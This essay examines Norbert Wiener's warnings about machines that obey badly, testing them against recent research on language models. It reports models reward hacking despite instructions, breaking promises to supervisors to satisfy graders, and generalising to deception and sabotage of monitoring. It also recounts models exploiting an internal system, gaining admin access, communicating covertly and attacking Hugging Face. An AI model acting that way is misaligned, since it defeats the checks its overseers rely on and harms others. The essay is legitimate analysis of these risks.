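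Pinker is right that a machine that understands language looks less likely to make the paw's kind of mistake. But it could understand a wish without pursuing it, just as a swindler understands what his victim wants. Pinker himself argues a few pages earlier that machines need not want to dominate anyone, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If goals are separate from intelligence, then intelligence doesn't guarantee the goal of doing what people meant. Russell makes the same distinction on the website Edge, where he writes that however accurate a machine's model of the world is, its decisions may look stupid to an ordinary person if the formula it uses to rank outcomes does not match human values.

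Pinker could answer that engineers will make "do what we mean" the goal and test for it. Experiments can now examine whether engineers are able to do this.

### Experiments on recent systems

Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on its measure of success in a way its designers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of disaster from AI. The survey begins with simple cases. A program that was supposed to race a boat drove it in circles to collect bonus items. A simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball hovered in front of it, which made the human judge think it had succeeded. These cases fit Wiener's account closely, but they don't test Pinker's objection because the programs could not understand what anyone meant.

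Language models do. Rogero reprints a table from June 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which gives the rate of reward hacking under different instructions. With the original prompt the rate was 80 per cent. It was still 80 per cent after "Please do not cheat", and 70 per cent after "Please do not reward hack". When METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it was 95 per cent. The table doesn't give the number of runs, so little hangs on the differences, but none of these plain requests came near to stopping the behaviour. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* reports a similar pattern across four scenarios, one of them adapted from a test in which Palisade Research had told models to win at chess. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after instructions not to. (Another model did the judging, from a single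 prompt.)

A model might still fail to connect a general instruction with the trick it was using. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) designed a sharper test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took a version of o3 from late in its training and trained two copies of it on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The copy taught that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, and the other copy 9 per cent. With a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

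Both copies could read the promise, and they often made their choice explicit in their written reasoning. They differed in what they believed about the grader. That is strong evidence for the reply to Pinker, although these versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the product OpenAI released. The study also weakens the case for Pinker's confidence in testing. A model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, as it does in an ordinary test.

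The result doesn't fit Wiener's stories neatly either. The monkey's paw carries out the one instruction it is given. A language model has both a criterion from its training and a request from its user, and here the model broke a promise to the people it was talking with to satisfy the criterion. Someone who saw only the conversation would call it disobedient. Wiener's checkers machine had no such conflict because its criterion and the request were the same.

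Measurements from 2026 suggest that the problem is common, at least in tests. Rogero reports METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of one programming test. The coding company Cursor used another model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a different test. The reviewer judged that in 63 per cent of the successful runs, Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution instead of working it out. Rates of serious misconduct are much lower in ordinary use. The research group Transluce found flagrant or highly consequential cases in nearly 2 per cent of the real coding transcripts it examined. It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more. Two of the studies in Rogero's survey found that they generally do, each with one company's models as an exception, and another found the reverse.

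Wiener's point about ataxia also has a recent example. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months in 2026 exploiting an internal software system, at first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator privileges. OpenAI could have stopped the training at any time, but it did not know it had a reason to until the models' activity crashed the system in early July. It then removed their access, patched the holes and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set.

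### The clever slave

The 1960 essay contains another argument about obedience, which is in tension with the wish stories. Wiener writes that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but that it is also self-contradictory. A master wants his slave to be intelligent enough to be useful but also subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Wiener imagines a Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman and supposes that the Greek must often have ended up running his master's life. The philosopher is dangerous because he understands too much to simply obey, whereas the danger of the monkey's paw is that it obeys without understanding anything.

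The conflict is hard to escape when a master gives an order that would ruin him, because a slave can't both carry it out and use his judgement on the master's behalf. Russell's robot uses its judgement, which is why it would have objected to Midas's wish. The more often the robot is right, the more its owner will rely on its estimate of what he wants, and so the more he will resemble the Roman.

Wiener's stronger suggestion, that intelligence itself leads to insubordination, doesn't follow from the example of the Greek slave, who had a life and interests of his own before he was enslaved. Pinker traces the human urge to dominate to natural selection, and Russell says that a robot, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own. But training may give a machine something that works like interests. Rogero describes Anthropic experiments in which models that learned to reward hack also became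 far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Nobody had asked for this behavior, even through careless wording. One of the more successful countermeasures was to tell the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so that they were still following instructions when they cheated. Why this helps is poorly understood.

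## Evidence from human practice: responsibility, war games and expert critics

Wiener's Greek slave was dangerous because he thought for himself. *God & Golem, Inc.* also describes a kind of manager who prefers meek, self-effacing subordinates. They work hard but are generally useless once he stops directing them. When he learns that machines can do some of their work, he is delighted, because a machine is fast and dependable and never talks back. Wiener calls him a gadget worshiper and says he exists under communism as well as free enterprise.

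People are drawn to machines partly because they admire their speed and accuracy. Wiener suspects that people also want to escape responsibility for dangerous decisions, a motive he admits is "harder to establish in any concrete case". They place the responsibility on chance, on superiors or on a machine that they don't fully understand but take to be objective. Wiener gives the example of castaways who draw lots to decide whom to eat first. He also cites firing squads, where some men are given blank cartridges so that each can believe he did not kill, and Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps and claimed at his trial that he had only followed orders. Wiener expects the official who presses the button in the next atomic war to soothe his conscience in the same way.

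None of these cases involves a machine, and some are better evidence of motive than others. Castaways have a good reason to draw lots even if none of them minds taking the blame, because lots are fair and stop the strong from choosing the weak. Eichmann's defence shows what he hoped a court would excuse, which may not be why he obeyed. The blanks are the best evidence because they do nothing to help the execution, but the organisers supply them, so they show what the organisers think soldiers need. The cases make it plausible that people find relief in uncertain responsibility, but they can't show how often people hand decisions to computers for that relief.

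Wiener left the motive more open in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview on 24 February 1964, three weeks before he died. He said that people who leave everything to the machine are heading for trouble, "whether you call it laziness or cowardice". He guessed that people used computers intelligently in 10 per cent of cases, and said they often used them to buy intelligence that wasn't there.

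He also compares the gadget worshiper to a sorcerer. He points out that the Black Mass makes sense only if one accepts the Church's teaching that a priest's consecration gives the bread real power. The sorcerer accepts this teaching and uses the power for himself. Simon Magus, who gave simony its name, tried to bargain with Saint Peter for the Christians' miraculous powers. In both cases the power is good but the purpose is wrong, so Wiener can defend building and studying automata as legitimate curiosity.

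Using automation for a base end is a different charge from using it to evade blame. A factory owner may automate for profit and accept full responsibility for the results, while an official may use a computer to avoid blame when carrying out a decent policy. The comparison also gives no test for telling a base end from an acceptable one. Wiener counts using automation "to further personal profit" as a sin. Taken literally, that would condemn a baker who buys an automatic oven.

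### Experiments on delegating a lie

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on how people behave when a machine can cheat for them. In the first main study, 597 people in the United States watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls totalled 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while the rest had to instruct, in one of three ways, a simple program to report for them. A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional and found nearly the same rates of honesty among those who delegated.

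| Method of reporting | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Rules | Stated what to report for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat with rules, a participant has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 2. With the dial, he can ask for profit without specifying any false reports. Wiener mentions a similar old practice, in which a traveller vows to sacrifice the first living creature he sees after a safe return, leaving the choice of victim to chance.

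It would be rash to count the 85 per cent who did not choose the dial's honest setting as determined cheats. Only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so people turning the dial at random would have chosen it about 14 per cent of the time. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern with different labels on the dial, but some participants may have picked a middle setting without much thought.

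Wiener's claim is about why people delegate, and the second study is evidence against it. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when they could give vague instructions. Vagueness changed what people asked for, but about half delegated whichever kind of instruction they had to use. After two later studies, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. The stakes were also much lower than those Wiener had in mind. Nobody was going to blame the participants over 25 cents, so they were probably protecting their opinion of themselves.

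The later studies support Wiener's picture of the subordinate who never objects. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person and for a language model. In a die-roll task, they showed no clear tendency to ask the model for more cheating. In a second task, where they could under-report their earnings to avoid a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross, they asked the model for slightly more. The difference in how often the agents complied was much larger. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 per cent with die rolls and 60 per cent with taxes. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. A flat, task-specific prohibition at the end of the user's instructions curbed their cheating best.

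People use other people in this way too. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people chose human agents to decide how much money to give away, and tended to choose those who gave least. The paper's own experiment used a game in which a group risks losing everything unless its members contribute enough to a common fund, and it showed that delegation can also make people more cooperative.

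### War games without experts

Wiener worried most about the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the 1960 essay, he thinks it quite likely that people will use learning machines to program the pushing of the button. Samuel's program could learn from real games of checkers, but a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to teach it would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would keep changing in the meantime. It would have to train on a war game with invented rules. If those rules define victory badly, Wiener writes, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival.

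Suppose the game awards one point for each enemy missile site that a plan destroys. Plan A destroys 60 sites and loses 5 of the country's own cities, while plan B destroys 80 and loses 50. The machine picks B, by 80 to 60. If the designers deduct a point for each lost city, A wins by 55 to 30. If they deduct only 0.4 of a point, B wins again, by 60 to 58. So someone has to decide how much the cities count, as well as include them in the rules.

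A checkers program could correct its weights using the results of past games. Wiener says nobody can do the same for nuclear war because there are "no experts in atomic warfare", meaning that nobody has been through a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. He also thought many people had reasons to underestimate the damage. If nuclear war could only be self-destructive, the armed services would lose much of their purpose and the missile companies would lose an ideal market.

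Wiener conflates not knowing what counts as success in an atomic war with not knowing what would happen in one. Nobody has to fight such a war to know that the country should survive it, so anyone can correct a criterion that leaves survival out. But people lack the experience to forecast how many would starve, or whether the enemy would back down. Even with a perfect criterion, a machine's forecasts of these would still be guesses.

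The same ignorance limits the alternative he offered in the interview. He wanted systems that would show what happens if people press the button in many different circumstances and, importantly, "tell us when not to push the button". Such a system would need the missing experience for its forecasts. Its mistakes would usually be easier to repair, though, because leaders who wrongly hold back can often reconsider and leaders who wrongly fire cannot. (Planners who feared losing their missiles to a surprise attack would have disputed this.)

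### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had chosen the original action knew about the replacement.

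In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear step by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

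Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed its play most when the game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, after which defeat was final, it used them in every game and won six of eight against other models. This looks like Wiener's victory on points, since a rule about when the game ended seems to have changed how much destruction the model would accept. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

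The study has other limits as a test of Wiener's fear. It covered only twenty-one games, and the instructions described some leaders as risk-tolerant or unpredictable. The models had not trained on the game, so the results don't show what a machine would do after learning to win it. Payne also says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He is more concerned with their use as advisers, which defence ministries are already exploring.

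### Who presses the button

Governments have agreed, at least in principle, that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States committed in 2022 to keeping human control over critical actions in the use of these weapons, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that China, Russia, India and Pakistan have made similar statements.

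The wording varies from country to country, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds no shared understanding of terms such as "human control" and "human-in-the-loop". In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone accountable.

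Wiener's example shows how little keeping a human in the loop may achieve by itself. His official presses the button but still tells himself that the decision was not really his. Kimball describes how automation bias can also make human control empty, because people under stress trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. A leader with this bias needn't be a coward; he may honestly believe that the machine's analysis is better, particularly if it has given him a short list of options and he has only a few minutes to choose.

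Kimball wants the major nuclear states to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation. The timing is poor for treaties, as New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes this lapse but suggests that states may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI questions. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that American and Chinese security experts proposed safeguards for military AI in September 2026 that would build on the Biden–Xi statement.

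### Handles, fail-safe devices and the division of work

A firebreak is a kind of fail-safe device, which makes a system fail harmlessly. Wiener's example is a pump designed to empty itself instead of exploding if it breaks down. He considers such devices legitimate and useful against a danger that engineers understand, but of very little value against one that nobody has recognised. He writes that such unrecognised dangers "do not bear a label on their face". The designers of a firebreak would have to list the actions that lead to nuclear war, and the firebreak would not stop a harmless-looking action that they had left off.

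The handle that Wiener wanted in a self-steering car doesn't need such a list, because a driver who sees a danger in time can react to it even if the engineers never thought of it.

Wiener had belonged to a group developing artificial limbs, machines that kept a person in control more thoroughly. A man who has lost his hand at the wrist still has most of the muscles that moved it, and they produce electrical signals when he tenses them. Circuits can amplify these signals to drive motors in an artificial hand. Pressure gauges in its fingers can then work vibrators on the skin of the stump to give him a substitute for touch. The man decides what to do and feels the result, while the machine carries out the movement.

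Wiener proposes dividing thinking between people and computers, to "render unto man the things which are man's" and to the computer what is the computer's. He gives two reasons for keeping people involved. One is that human purposes come first, which holds however capable the machines are. The other is that the brain can work with vague ideas, as it does in poems and novels, while a computer would have to reject them as formless. The second reason is now much weaker, because language models can write passable poems from vague requests.

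### The translator and the doctor

Wiener develops the partnership most fully for translation. The United States and Russia each needed to know what the other was saying, and human translators were scarce. A learning machine might help, but it would need a criterion of merit, and nobody could write rules for deciding whether a translation is good. The usual test is whether a translation gives its readers the same impression that the original gave its own readers.

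Because that is hard to measure, Wiener suggests a simpler check. One machine translates an English text into Danish, and an independent machine translates the Danish back into English. Someone who knows English can then judge, without knowing any Danish, whether the result is recognisably equivalent to the original.

Wiener calls the check necessary but not sufficient. It certainly isn't sufficient, because a bad translation can pass. If both machines simply copied the text, the English would come back perfect without ever having been translated into Danish. But the check isn't strictly necessary either, because a good translation can fail it. "Hun er gift" is a correct Danish translation of "She is married", but *gift* also means poison, and a poor second machine might return "She is poison".

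Wiener therefore wants an expert translator to act as critic, correcting the machine's exercises as a schoolteacher corrects a pupil's. In time the machine might learn enough to need only an occasional refresher course. The office would still employ an expert whose judgement it could trust, because a small error can have large consequences when policy depends on the text. But the expert could get through much more work. The machine could also offer several grammatical versions of each sentence during translation, and the critic would choose the one that best fits the sense.

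Machine translation began badly but eventually went far better than Wiener expected. In 1966 an American government committee found it slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding collapsed. Around 1990, IBM researchers had programs learn from existing human translations, such as those of the Canadian parliament's proceedings. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and general-purpose language models now translate too. Wiener was right to put his hopes in learning from people rather than in a complete set of rules, but the programs learned mostly from translators who did not know they were teaching a machine. He also thought that an expert working with a machine was the best anyone could hope for, but people now read machine translations every day with no translator involved. Many professional translators do work much as he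 proposed, by correcting a machine's draft.

Wiener thinks the same reasoning applies to medical diagnosis "with equal or even greater force". A machine may pick out facts for the doctor to use, but he sees no need for it to complete the diagnosis alone. He expects a diagnostic machine with a "closed, permanent policy" to cause illness and deaths sooner or later. He objects partly to the permanence, because he thinks people must keep readjusting any machine as knowledge and circumstances change. If the doctor completes the diagnosis, the doctor is also responsible for it, although a doctor who approves whatever the machine suggests does little to catch its mistakes.

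Developers now train language models in a way that resembles the translation office. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. As in Wiener's scheme, human judgement guides the machine where nobody can write the rules. The resemblance doesn't show that the method descends from his proposal, and there are large differences. Many raters replace the one expert, and usually a second model learns to predict their ratings and replaces them for most of the training. Payne suspects that this training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without a deadline, though he can't prove it from outside OpenAI. If he is right, the restraint the model learned from its raters didn't hold when the games had a deadline.

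A human critic helps only if he can judge the result. A translator who knows both languages can judge a translation within minutes, and a doctor can often judge a treatment by how the patient fares. The person who approved the simulated claw could not see well enough to judge what it had done. Nobody could properly judge a plan for nuclear war until after it had failed. Wiener saw this, and ended his chapter on expert critics by reminding readers that atomic warfare has no experts. A retired general could still say which of two war plans looked better, but a machine that learned from his answers would get better at writing plans that look good to retired generals, whether or not those plans would work.
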